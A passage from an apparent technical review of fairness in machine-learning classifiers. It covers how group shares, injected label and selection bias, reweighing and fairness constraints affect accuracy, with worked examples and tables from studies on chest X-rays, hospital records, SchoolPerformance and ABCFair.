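Random splits of the data gave slopes between −1.0 and 0.8, so the effects of sex and race in the chest X-rays are indistinguishable from noise. Larrazabal and colleagues found a stronger effect of sex. One likely reason for the difference is that these networks had trained on 33,237 X-rays of both sexes before the mix changed. When Alloula and colleagues trained networks from scratch, the effects on the loss were about ten times as large as when they retrained only the last layer.

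The separation between groups predicted these effects fairly well. Across the three real data sets, the correlation between separation and sensitivity to the mix was between 0.33 and 0.93 when training adjusted the whole network or started from scratch, though each correlation rests on only five to eleven attributes. Three other explanations were that a group benefits if it was rare in the first round of training, if the network was initially inaccurate on it, or if its labels were unbalanced. None of these factors correlated consistently with sensitivity across the data sets. For the online comments, though, initial accuracy and label imbalance had correlations of 0.93 and −0.95 with sensitivity, so they explain the pattern there as well as separation does.

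To test for a causal link, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the groups' representations together during the first round of training on the chest X-rays. The separation fell by about 13%, and the average slope for five attributes fell from 1.0 points to zero. But overall accuracy also fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, which is too large a loss for removing a one-point dependence. The weaker network may also depend less on its training mix for reasons other than the smaller separation.

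The correlations were between 0.60 and 0.95 for CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two large networks each trained on over a million images. Balancing the viewing angle or type of scanner raised the accuracy of the affected groups by two to three points, compared with leaving the group out. Balancing sex or race had little effect. Before collecting data, a hospital could measure the separation and spend its budget on the attributes where it is large.

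Alloula and colleagues also tried Rolf and colleagues' formula on these data and found the estimates too unstable to use. For one sex in the chest X-rays, the estimate of a single parameter was 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746. The formula requires a group's error to fall as its records increase, and here the error hardly fell.

A gap between groups can persist even where their shares of the training data do not matter. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares 117 chest X-ray models built on nine public image networks. Within a hospital, race groups differed significantly in their false-positive rates at a shared cut-off, but their AUCs did not differ significantly in any model. In most models, the groups with lower false-positive rates also had lower recall, as if their cut-off were higher. Changing the groups' shares of the training data does not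 change their base rates, so it is the wrong way to close such a gap.

### Adding patients from another hospital

In practice, extra records for a small group usually have to come from another source, and they differ in other ways too. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this on intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals, each with more than 2,000 patients. For each hospital, they trained a classifier on 1,000 records and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 training records from one of the other hospitals. As a control, they trained on 2,000 records from the same hospital, to separate the effect of the source from that of a larger training set.

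The control generally improved accuracy, both overall and for the racial groups, but some other hospital's data usually helped more. At one hospital, every possible addition raised accuracy overall and for Black and White patients but lowered it for patients recorded as "other".

When Tan and colleagues added a second hospital's records to the training data, they found no significant relationship for any group between the change in its share and the change in its accuracy with logistic regression or boosted trees. Neither the number of records added from the group nor a score for how similar the two hospitals' patients were predicted the change in accuracy. With a third type of model, a neural network for sequences (LSTM), all three measures predicted the change for Black patients but not for the other groups.

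Two problems weaken these null results. At one hospital, 41 of 2,762 patients are Black, so a test set of 400 contains about six Black patients, and one changed prediction moves the accuracy for that group by about 17 points. The design also changes the hospital and the group share together, so other differences between hospitals could hide a real benefit from a larger share. The experiments with a sliding mix do not have this second problem.

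Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis on MIMIC-IV, a set of records from a Boston hospital. They treated planned, emergency and urgent admissions as three sources and predicted death in hospital. The correlations they report appear to pair each group's share with a different group's accuracy, since the changes listed for Asian patients match those given elsewhere for Black patients. Matching Black patients' share with their own accuracy gives a correlation of about −0.25 over nine combinations, so there is still no sign that a larger share improves accuracy.

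They found that the base rate was a better predictor. For each group, they calculated the mean discrepancy, which is the difference between the share of patients the model predicts to be positive and the share who are. This equals the difference between the numbers of false positives and false negatives, divided by the number of patients. The error rate is the sum of those two numbers divided by the number of patients, so it cannot be smaller than the mean discrepancy. If 10 of 100 patients die and the model predicts 25 deaths, at least 15 predictions are wrong and accuracy cannot exceed 85%.

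Adding a source often changes this discrepancy, and in the minority groups accuracy tended to fall when the discrepancy rose. Part of that correlation follows from the arithmetic, and the odds argument plausibly explains the rest. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients die and the added hospital has a rate of 20%. The pooled rate is 15%, which multiplies the odds that the model learns by about 1.6 if its inputs don't distinguish the hospitals. A cut-off of 0.5 then acts like one of 0.39 for the first hospital's patients. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the source that reduces the discrepancy most for the group in question. They calculated the discrepancy on the test patients, so a hospital following this advice would need to set aside some of its own labelled patients from training.

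Calibration can also correct predictions that are too high or too low. Tan and colleagues held out 200 records from the same mixture as the training data and used them to fit isotonic regression, which replaces each predicted probability with the observed rate among similar predictions without reversing the order of any two patients. The table shows the change in each group's accuracy, in percentage points, from the original model with 1,000 records. "Best" and "worst" refer to the added source that turned out best or worst for that group.

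| | Black patients | Other patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best source, no calibration | 4.2 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| Best source, calibration | 3.4 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| Median source, no calibration | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Median source, calibration | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Worst source, no calibration | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst source, calibration | −5.9 | −13.0 | 1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining source selection with calibration gives the highest best case and a better worst case. Their figures support this only for White patients. Calibration lowered the best case for Black patients. It also made the worst case worse for them, though by less than the uncertainty in the estimates, and much worse for the "other" group. The 200 calibration records probably caused this. White patients are the majority at 11 of the 12 hospitals, so a single correction for all patients mostly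 fits them. Half of the records also come from the added hospital, whose base rate may have caused the original problem.

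## Training data biased on purpose, tested on unbiased data

Most of the experiments so far scored classifiers against recorded labels, which may share the bias of the training data. To avoid this problem, some researchers assume an existing data set is unbiased, then drop or mislabel some of the training records and leave the test records unchanged. Correcting the bias they added raises accuracy, and they can measure by how much.

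### A model of missing and mislabelled positives

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, set out a model of bias that later experiments have adopted. They compare an advantaged group A, whose training records are accurate, with a disadvantaged group B, whose records are not. Each group has its own best rule for predicting the label from the features. (If one rule were best for both groups, a learner could find it from group A alone and the bias would not matter.)

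They assume that the best rule accepts the same share of both groups. They also assume that a person's true label contradicts the rule with the same probability η in both groups, where η is below one half and does not depend on the features. The two groups therefore have equal base rates.

Bias affects group B's records in up to three ways. Each positive stays in the training data with probability β_pos, and each negative with probability β_neg. Each remaining positive then gets a negative label with probability ν.

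Suppose that η is 0.2, group B has 200 people, and the best rule accepts half of them. The training data include only a fifth of the positives and all of the negatives.

| Group B | True labels | After the loss | With a weight of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people the best rule accepts | 80 positive, 20 negative | 16 positive, 20 negative | 80 to 20 |
| 100 people the best rule rejects | 20 positive, 80 negative | 4 positive, 80 negative | 20 to 80 |

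The training data now has 16 positives and 20 negatives among the people whom the best rule accepts. A learner that minimises errors on these records predicts negative for them, as it does for everyone else in the group. That prediction is right for 20% of the original 100 people, while predicting positive would be right for 80%. Across group B, accuracy falls from 80% to 50% and recall from 80% to zero.

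Removing four fifths of group B's positives from the training data divides the odds of being positive by five. A cut-off of 0.5 on the biased data therefore acts like a cut-off of 0.83 on the true probability, and people with a true probability of 0.8 are classified as negative. Counting each remaining positive five times corrects this, and accuracy, precision and recall in group B all return to 80%. Resampling usually lowers accuracy to raise recall because it moves a group's cut-off away from 0.5, but here it moves the cut-off back to 0.5.

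The classifier goes wrong only when β_pos is less than η/(1 − η) times β_neg. In this example, η/(1 − η) is 0.25. If the features predicted the label perfectly, η would be zero, and even losing most of the positives would not change the best rule. This fits González-Zelaya and colleagues' results on well-separated artificial data.

The weight can be calculated from group A because the two groups have equal true base rates. Group A has one positive for every negative, while the biased records of group B have 20 positives to 100 negatives, so each positive in group B needs a weight of five. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing uses the overall base rate instead of group A's. If group A also has 200 people, reweighing triples group B's odds, which is less than the full correction but enough to restore the right rule, because the ratio of 16 to 20 becomes 2.4 to 1.

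The same approach works for wrong labels. Suppose nobody is missing from the data, but a recruiter has marked half of group B's positives as negative. The 100 people whom the best rule accepts now have 40 positive and 60 negative labels, so the classifier rejects them. The whole group has 50 positive and 150 negative labels, so balancing the two gives each positive a weight of three. The 40 positives then count as 120 against 60 negatives, and the classifier accepts the 100 people.

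When labels are wrong, matching the base rates does not always get the cut-off exactly right. It works in the model because everyone's true probability is either 0.8 or 0.2, so the cut-off can be some way from 0.5 without changing any decision. If probabilities were spread more evenly, the true base rate were 25% and half the positives were mislabelled, the weight would be 2.33 and group B's effective cut-off would be 0.6 instead of 0.5.

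### Which remedies recover the best rule

A learner can impose a fairness condition instead of weighting records. Among the classifiers that meet the condition on the biased data, it picks the one with the fewest errors on that data. Blum and Stangl worked out which remedies recover the best rule, assuming unlimited data. The table gives their results, with one change in the last row.

| Remedy | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both |
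|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recall (equal opportunity) | Yes, under a condition | Yes, under a condition | Yes, under a condition |
| Equal recall and equal false-positive rates (equalised odds) | Yes, under a condition | No | No |
| Weighting group B to group A's base rate | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Equal rates of favourable predictions (demographic parity) | No | Sometimes | No |

Equal recall works because the bias hits positives at random. In the example with missing positives, the best rule accepts 16 of group B's 20 recorded positives, or 80%, just as in group A. The best rule therefore meets the condition on the biased data, and rejecting all of group B does not. A classifier could reject everyone in both groups, but that produces many errors if group A is large. The best rule beats it when

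$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\,\beta_{pos}(1-2\nu)-\eta\,\beta_{neg}\big]>0$$

where *r* is group B's share of the population before the bias. A similar inequality rules out accepting everyone. The example meets both unless group B makes up more than about 94% of the population. If group B is at most a quarter of the population, both hold for any η below one third, however severe the bias.

Equalised odds fails with wrong labels because positives mislabelled as negatives count as false positives when the classifier accepts them. In the recruiter example, the best rule accepts 40% of group B's recorded negatives (60 of 150) but only 20% of group A's. This difference violates equalised odds, so the learner has to choose a worse rule.

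Requiring demographic parity fails when positives are missing, because the best rule accepts 36 of the 120 remaining people in group B (30%) but half of group A. Blum and Stangl also rule out parity for wrong labels, but mislabelling removes nobody, so the best rule still accepts half of each group and satisfies parity. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derived conditions under which a parity constraint recovers the best rule. In the recruiter example, it does so if the groups are the same size. Weighting the records until the base rates match is different from requiring parity from a classifier, and it works for missing positives.

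Sharma and Deshpande explain why a separate cut-off for each group is enough. If *q* is a person's true probability of being positive, the probability in group B's biased records is

$$\tilde q=\frac{(1-\nu)\,q}{(1-c)\,q+c},\qquad c=\frac{\beta_{neg}}{\beta_{pos}}$$

This rises steadily with *q*, so the bias does not change how people rank within the group. In the example with missing positives, *c* is five and a true probability of 0.5 becomes one sixth. Leaving the biased data unweighted and using a cut-off of 0.17 for group B would therefore have the same effect as a weight of five. They also extended the result on equal recall to data in which η varies from person to person, and to any data if the classifier may decline to decide uncertain cases.

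Weighting can fail when two biases offset each other in the base rate. Suppose group B has 100 positives and 300 negatives, and the features predict the label perfectly. If 60 of the positives are mislabeled as negative and four fifths of the true negatives are missing, the data contains 40 labeled positives and 120 labeled negatives. The base rate is still 25%, the same as group A's, so the weight is one and changes nothing. But the people who should be accepted have 40 positive labels and 60 negative ones, so the classifier rejects the whole group. Requiring equal recall still recovers the best rule here, provided group B is less than about 83% of the population. Blum and Stangl give a slightly milder case, in which the best rule and rejecting the whole group do equally well on the training data.

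### Fairness methods under 110 kinds of bias

Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, injected this kind of bias into the training data of four standard data sets (Adult, COMPAS, German credit and bank marketing) and one synthetic one. They kept 10% to 100% of the disadvantaged group's positives, in steps of 10 points, and independently did the same for its negatives, which gave 100 combinations. In ten other settings they mislabelled 0% to 90% of the group's positives. They trained nine fairness methods on all 110 versions of each data set, repeated everything five times and always tested on the original test records.

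Many of the methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias grew. A plain logistic regression trained on the unbiased data was often both more accurate and fairer than a fairness method trained on the biased data. Three methods stayed stable in both accuracy and fairness: reweighing, a variant that keeps adjusting the weights during training, and exponentiated gradient. Exponentiated gradient also trains a series of classifiers on reweighted data, then picks one at random for each prediction. The last two of these methods had smaller gaps between groups than plain reweighing. A version of exponentiated gradient that produces a single classifier was very unstable.

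Sharma and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why reweighing is stable. It shows that the average loss on the reweighed biased data is between α²/4 and 4/α times the loss on the original data, where α is the size of the smallest group-outcome cell divided by that of the largest. These bounds do not depend on how many records went missing, but they are very wide. In the Adult data α is about 0.08, so the reweighed loss could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 51 times the loss on the original data. A second theorem limits the trained classifier's error to 16/α³ times the best possible error, plus a term that shrinks with more data. Even when all four cells are the same size, so that α is 1, the limit is 16 times the best possible error plus that term.

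The odds argument is a more direct explanation. The table applies it to the Adult cell counts, assuming that the original labels are true and that the model is flexible and has each person's sex as an input. It shows the true probability of a high income that a woman must exceed to get a favourable prediction.

| Bias in the women's training records | Untreated | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.28 |
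| 90% of high earners missing | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| 90% of low earners missing | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 90% of high earners mislabelled | Nobody accepted | 0.41 |

Reweighing always gives women the overall ratio of high to low earners. That ratio depends mostly on the men's records, so damage to the women's records hardly affects it. The resulting cut-off is stable but never quite right, and when the training data is unbiased, reweighing loses some accuracy, as Kamiran and Calders found. A stable error rate therefore does not mean that reweighing has recovered the best classifier.

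Sharma and colleagues also found that logistic regression without any fairness method stayed fairly stable, which seems surprising given the first column. This may be because high-earning women are only 3.6% of the Adult data, so rejecting all of them would add at most 3.6 percentage points to the overall error rate. Women's recall would fall much more.

### Missing people and wrong labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the two kinds of bias on seven data sets, also with unbiased test data. They measured how much harm there is to repair, but did not test any form of resampling. In one set of experiments they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, regardless of label. In another they relabelled a share of the group's positives as negative. The table shows the recall gap in percentage points,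 averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the AUC for predicting a person's group from the other features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Data and attribute | No bias | Group absent | 20% of positives mislabelled | 80% mislabelled | AUC for group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 62 | 0.99 |
| Crime, race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 62 | 0.98 |
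| Adult, sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 52 | 0.93 |
| Skin images, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 21 | 0.89 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 22 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 21 | 0.69 |
| Employment, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0.68 |

Removing a whole group from the training data usually changed the gap by only a few points. On the Adult data, removing every woman lowered balanced accuracy from 77% to 76%. Mislabelling a fifth of the women's positive examples widened the recall gap as much as removing all women. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised under-representation and should worry more about wrong labels.

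The results are consistent with Blum and Stangl's because the two studies define under-representation differently. Ceccon and colleagues removed positives and negatives in equal proportion, which leaves the group's ratio of positives to negatives unchanged, so by the odds argument its cut-off should not move either. Blum and Stangl's model lets positives and negatives go missing at different rates, and in its simplest form only positives go missing. Giving women's positives more weight is therefore a remedy for a hospital that sees too few sick women relative to healthy ones, but not for one that sees too few women overall.

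The last column helps to explain why wrong labels do more harm on some data sets than on others. These classifiers did not have the protected attribute as an input, but other features can reveal it. When they reveal it almost perfectly, as in the X-rays, the classifier learns to reject the mislabelled group. When they reveal little about it, as in the employment data, the wrong labels lower recall in both groups and the gap between them hardly changes, so a small gap after mislabelling does not mean that recall was unaffected.

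They also report that when a fifth of a group's positives are mislabelled, leaving the group out of the training data may be better than including it. Leaving it out narrowed the recall gap in six of the eight cases, but the change was larger than its standard deviation only for marital status.

### When only the mix of groups differs

In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021) study when enforcing fairness on biased training data improves accuracy on the target population, the people the classifier will be used on. They assume that the training data and the target population differ only in the proportion of each group, so a classifier's error within each group is the same in both.

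If the fairness rule is equal error rates, the answer depends on the majority's share of the target population. Enforcing the rule lowers overall accuracy when that share is at least

$$\frac{e_{\text{min}}-e_{\text{fair}}}{e_{\text{min}}-e_{\text{maj}}}$$

where *e*_min and *e*_maj are the minority's and the majority's error rates without the rule, and *e*_fair is the rate that both groups have with it. Suppose that the classifier is wrong for 30% of the minority and 10% of the majority, and that the rule makes it wrong for 18% of both. The threshold is (30 − 18) / (30 − 10) = 60%. In a population split evenly between the groups, the rule lowers the error from 20% to 18%. If the majority makes up 80% of the population, it raises the error from 14% to 18%.

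Maity and colleagues proved that enforcing equalised odds fully recovers the best classifier for the target population if three conditions hold. The best classifier must itself satisfy equalised odds on the target population. Its errors for each combination of group and outcome must be the same in the training data and the target. The overall share of positives must also be the same in both, although the mix of groups among the positives, or among the negatives, may differ by any amount. Small departures from the last condition do no harm, but with large ones, enforcing equalised odds can lower accuracy even though the best classifier is fair. Dropping positives from only one group breaks the last condition because it lowers the overall share of positives.

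They tested the theory on the COMPAS data, with four groups defined by sex and race. They trained logistic regressions with exponentiated gradient, using either a tight limit on differences in error rates or one so loose that it had no effect. They then scored each classifier on an ordinary random test set and on a balanced one, which they made by subsampling the test records so that the four groups were equally large and the share of reoffenders stayed the same. The table shows the average accuracy over 100 random splits for this experiment and for the same experiment on the Adult data.

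| | Balanced test data | Original test mix |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, fairness enforced | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| COMPAS, not enforced | 63.4% | 66.8% |
| Adult, fairness enforced | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Adult, not enforced | 84.8% | 84.7% |

On COMPAS, enforcing fairness raised accuracy by 1.8 points on the balanced test data but lowered it by 0.8 points on the original mix, so a researcher with only the original test set would have reported lower accuracy.

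The balanced test set is not necessarily the unbiased one, though. Most criminal defendants are men, so using equal numbers of men and women is a choice about how much errors about each group should count, not a better estimate of who will come before the courts. Both test sets also use the original labels, so the experiment does not show whether fairness corrects for wrong labels.

Reweighing looks worse when classifiers are tested only on biased data. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulated loan applications in 16 scenarios, varying the group shares and the penalty on one group's credit scores. With boosted trees trained on all the data at once, reweighing lowered a combined score for predictive performance in every scenario and usually narrowed the gaps between groups only slightly. They describe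 no separate test set with unpenalised scores, so a classifier that undid the penalty would probably have scored lower for doing so. Their simulated groups also differ in wealth and employment before any penalty, so their base rates differ too, and reweighing would be expected to lower accuracy even without the injected bias.

### When nobody knows the right weight

An experimenter who deleted four fifths of the positives knows that the right weight is five, but a bank with real loan records does not know how many good customers are missing, or whether any are. The table shows the results for the 200 people in group B with other weights.

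| Weight on positives | Correct if the data kept | Prediction for group B | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Effective cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All positives | Everyone negative | 50% | – | 0% | 0.83 |
| 2 | Half | Best rule | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.71 |
| 5 | A fifth | Best rule | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 10 | A tenth | Best rule | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.33 |
| 25 | One in 25 | Everyone positive | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.17 |

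Any weight between 1.25 and 20 gives the right rule, so the guess can be wrong by a factor of almost four in either direction. For the example with wrong labels, an inequality in Blum and Stangl's proof gives a range of 1.5 to 9. The range is this wide only because nobody in the model has a true probability between 0.2 and 0.8. In real data many people do, and any wrong weight misclassifies some of them. With a weight of 10, the classifier accepts people with a probability of 0.4, who are more likely to be negative than positive. Small errors in the weight reduce accuracy only slightly, because they affect only people whose probability is near 0.5.

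Correcting for a bias that does not exist is a more serious mistake. The 120 records of group B might be complete, with a true base rate of 17%. The records look the same whether or not people are missing from them, but the right prediction differs.

| | Four fifths of positives are missing | Nobody is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No weight | Accuracy 50%, recall 0% | Accuracy 83%, recall 0% |
| Weight of five | Accuracy 80%, precision 80%, recall 80% | Accuracy 80%, precision 44%, recall 80% |

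Weighting raises accuracy by 30 points if the positives are missing and lowers it by about three if they are not. On accuracy alone, it would be the better choice if the chance that they are missing is more than one in ten. This example favors weighting, because the people whose predictions change have a recorded probability of 44%, which is close to the cut-off. With a weight of 25, accuracy would fall from 83% to 17% if no positives were missing. Precision also falls more than accuracy, which matters to a lender who bears the cost of defaults.

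Statistical checks on the training data can suggest that it is biased but cannot confirm it. Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure based on how much better a classifier separates positives from negatives in one group than in the other. The measure needs no unbiased test labels, and it rose on nearly every data set when they mislabelled more positives, though it hardly changed on COMPAS. They offer no threshold for when the value is too high, and they acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data in which the groups really differ.

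Requiring equal recall avoids having to estimate a weight, but it relies on the best rule having equal recall in both groups, which is just as hard to check on biased records. Blum and Stangl admit that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They point to others where evidence from outside the records supports equal rates, such as crimes that two groups commit at similar rates but for which the police arrest one group far more often. For missing positives, an outside estimate of group B's base rate is enough to calculate the right weight, which is the true ratio of positives to negatives divided by the recorded ratio.

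## Data sets that carry both a biased and an unbiased label

Researchers who inject bias into a data set know which labels are wrong because they chose the errors, but real recruiters and lenders may make different kinds of errors. A more convincing test uses data on real people who each have two labels, one from a biased judge and one that reflects what happened. Researchers train a classifier on the biased labels and score it against both sets.

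### Why an ordinary test set hides the gain

An ordinary test set has the same label bias as the training data. With enough data, an untreated classifier learns the rule that matches those biased labels most often. Correcting the bias therefore lowers accuracy on this test set, unless the untreated classifier fitted its training data badly.

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 30% of a group's deserving members, at random. A person with a 60% chance of being deserving then has only a 42% chance of a favourable label. Among 100 such people, accepting everyone is right for 60 and rejecting everyone is right for 40, so a classifier that switches from rejecting to accepting gains 20 correct predictions. Against the judge's labels the same switch loses 16, because 42 of the labels are favourable and 58 are not. If the judge rejects a share ν of the deserving, the ordinary test counts a correction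 as a mistake for everyone whose true probability *q* satisfies

$$\frac{1}{2}<q<\frac{1}{2(1-\nu)}$$

With ν = 0.3, this covers everyone between 0.50 and 0.71.

### How SchoolPerformance got its two labels

*Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (Lenders and Calders, 2023) introduced a data set of 856 high school pupils that other researchers now call SchoolPerformance. The fullest account of it is in Lenders's doctoral thesis, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (2024).

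The unbiased label comes from public records and shows whether a pupil passed the third exam of a course. Lenders gives three reasons for treating it as fair between the sexes. Every pupil sat the exam, whereas an applicant rejected by a bank has no chance to show they would repay. Teachers usually mark with fixed criteria. The pass rates were 84.3% for girls and 80.8% for boys, a difference that could be due to chance with 428 pupils of each sex.

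The biased label comes from volunteers, whom Lenders and Calders recruited through social media and survey exchanges. Each volunteer saw profiles of eight pupils, with eight facts about each pupil and a name that revealed the pupil's sex. The volunteer ranked the pupils by expected performance and guessed their grades. Some volunteers first saw material that encouraged a stereotype, such as two boys with low grades beside a girl with a high one.

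In a pilot study, different volunteers graded the same profiles with the sex swapped. They gave some profiles lower grades when the profile was a boy's, so they were reacting to sex as well as the other facts.

For the experiments, Lenders turned the rankings into labels by marking the bottom two pupils in each group of eight as failing and the top two as passing. The published counts imply that the middle four kept their real exam results, so the biased label is a partly altered copy of the unbiased one. The table compares the two labels.

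| | Girls | Boys | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 84.3% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| Biased label is "pass" | 75.7% | 57.9% | 66.8% |
| Passed the exam, biased label "fail" | 54 | 105 | 159 |
| Failed the exam, biased label "pass" | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Accuracy of the biased label | 83.4% | 73.8% | 78.6% |
| Precision of the biased label | 94.8% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| Recall of the biased label | 85.0% | 69.7% | 77.5% |

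A classifier that copied the biased labels perfectly would have 100% accuracy on a test set with the same biased labels, but 78.6% against the exam results. Predicting that every pupil passes would be more accurate against the exam results, at 82.6%.

This bias is more complicated than the one Blum and Stangl modelled, because it wrongly fails girls as well as boys and depends on more than sex. The biased labels wrongly mark 66 of the 191 pupils with very high alcohol consumption as failing, including a slightly higher share of the girls (37%) than of the boys (34%). Boys are affected more overall partly because most of the heavy drinkers are boys. A separate cut-off for each sex can correct the average error for boys, but it cannot identify which boys the volunteers misjudged.

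### Massaging and window dressing

Lenders tested two methods that change the training data and two that change the learning algorithm. The data methods were Kamiran and Calders's massaging, which swaps the labels of borderline cases, and situation testing, which compares each pupil with similar pupils of the other sex to find unfair labels. The algorithmic methods were exponentiated gradient and a "meta" algorithm that maximises accuracy under a fairness constraint. The meta algorithm built its own classifier, while the other three methods ran with a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression. All results are averages over ten-fold cross-validation.

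Massaging and exponentiated gradient seemed to work well when scored on the biased labels. When scored on the exam results, they narrowed the parity gap but were less accurate than no treatment, which Lenders calls "window dressing". Situation testing did better, especially with logistic regression. Lenders shows these results on a chart without giving the numbers, and also states that the untreated classifier did worst on both accuracy and fairness, which contradicts the finding that massaging was less accurate than no treatment.

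The cell counts may explain why massaging could do harm here. It keeps the overall share of passes constant, so it would give both sexes a pass rate of 67%, although more than 80% of each passed the exam. It would change the labels of 38 boys from fail to pass and those of 38 girls from pass to fail. If it chose them at random from the eligible pupils, it would correct 24 labels and make 52 wrong, because nearly all the girls whom the biased label passes did pass the exam. A ranker should choose better than chance, but it would still have to change 38 girls' labels to fail.

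Lenders did not test reweighing, which would have the same weakness. On these labels it acts like a cut-off of about 0.41 for boys and 0.61 for girls. This makes passing harder for girls, too many of whom already fail under the biased labels. Weights that restored the true pass rates would multiply the passes by 3.1 for boys and 1.7 for girls, but calculating those weights requires the exam results.

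### The ABCFair benchmark

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used SchoolPerformance in a larger comparison of ten methods. Four of the methods change the training data, five change the training process and one changes the finished predictions. They measured seven kinds of fairness, with sex and parents' education as the protected attributes in the school data. The classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer. They ran each method at five strengths and averaged the results over five random seeds with different splits.

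Accuracy fell as fairness rose on the biased test labels, as in most earlier studies, but it rose with fairness on the unbiased exam results. The methods that lost the least accuracy for their gain in fairness on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This reversal would be expected if a method does well on the biased test by staying close to the biased labels. It also casts doubt on the rankings in comparisons such as that of Chen and colleagues, who could test only on recorded labels.

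Two features of the data weaken this result. Most pupils passed, so any method that passes more pupils is likely to gain accuracy on the exam results, even if it chooses them badly. The right comparison is with passing everyone, which gives no parity gap and 82.6% accuracy. The test sets are also small. If a fifth of the pupils are in the test set, an accuracy of 80% varies by about three points between splits by chance.

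The ABCFair results also differ from Lenders's, in which two methods lost accuracy on the exam results. Defrance and colleagues do not state which version of Lenders's biased labels they used, but they may have used the second, which is based on the volunteers' grades. Its overall pass rate is 80%, much closer to the true rate, so methods that hold this rate constant would reduce accuracy less.

Defrance and colleagues show the school results only in charts, but they give figures for a task with a single label, predicting from US census data whether a person has public health insurance. The table shows the best accuracy that each method of changing the data reaches within a given limit on unfairness. A limit of 10% means no group's rate of positive predictions may differ from the overall rate by more than 10% of the overall rate. Without any of these methods, accuracy is 78.8%.

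| | Two groups, 10% limit | Sex, age and race, 50% limit | Sex, age and race, 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data repairer (alters features) | 77.6% | 78.9% | Not reached |
| Label flipping | 78.8% | 78.9% | Not reached |
| Prevalence sampling (resamples groups) | 78.8% | 78.8% | Not reached |
| Learning fair representations | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Separate cut-offs, for comparison | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.3% |

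Prevalence sampling, the method closest to those in the earlier sections, lost no measurable accuracy where it met the fairness limit, but it did not meet the tightest limit at any strength. Learning fair representations met some strict limits in a separate test on predicted probabilities, but its AUC there was 63.0%, compared with 81.2% without treatment.

### Which fairness measure suits which bias

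SchoolPerformance contains one kind of bias in one school subject. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023), in *How to be fair?*, model bias mathematically as a process that distorts a fair world into the observed data. They judge a method by its accuracy in the fair world.

The analysis uses two definitions of a fair world. Under statistical parity, the groups have equal base rates. Under "We're All Equal", two people with the same features have the same chance of a favourable label whatever their group, so base rates may differ if the features do. It combines each definition with two biases, wrong labels and missing people, both of which depend only on a person's group and true label. Each combination restricts what the biased data can look like.

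| | Labels are wrong | People are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates | The ranges of possible true base rates must overlap between groups | Any data set is possible |
| Equal chances given the same features | One group's recorded probabilities must be a straight-line function of the other's | The ratio of the groups' odds must be the same for every set of features |

One of their examples shows how the first condition works. It has 63 men, of whom 45 have a favourable label (71%), and 37 women, of whom 10 do (27%). Every man with a PhD has a favourable label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has an unfavourable one. Random errors would have left exceptions in both groups, so the men's labels must be right and their true base rate is 71%. A third of the women with a PhD have an unfavourable label, so the judge may have wrongly rejected up to a third of the deserving women.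 The women's true base rate is then between 27% and 41%. Even 41% is below the men's 71%, so wrong labels alone cannot explain the difference between men and women in these data.

The same data could arise if equally qualified men and women were equally likely to deserve acceptance but a judge rejected a third of the deserving women. They could also arise if the base rates were equal but some people were missing from the data. These explanations require different corrections, and nothing in the records favours one over the other.

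The type of bias also determines which fairness measure is a useful target. Wrong labels leave everyone in the data, so a fair classifier has the same parity gap on the biased records as in the fair world. If the true base rates are equal, closing that gap moves a model towards the right classifier. When people are missing, the mix of features in the records changes, so even a perfectly fair classifier has a parity gap on those records, as in Blum and Stangl's example of missing positives. A method that forces the gap to zero then overcorrects.

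Reweighing changes the odds in the training data, not the gap in the predictions. Favier and colleagues show that its weights exactly reverse the effect of people missing from the data if the overall share of positives has stayed the same. Anyone who uses reweighing is therefore implicitly assuming this kind of selection bias.

### Simulated bias with known answers

The theory was partly an attempt to explain an experiment by Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*. They criticised researchers for acknowledging label bias when designing methods but ignoring it when testing them. They generated synthetic data that satisfied both ideas of fairness, injected increasing amounts of label bias or selection bias, and measured classifiers' F1 on both the biased and the fair version.

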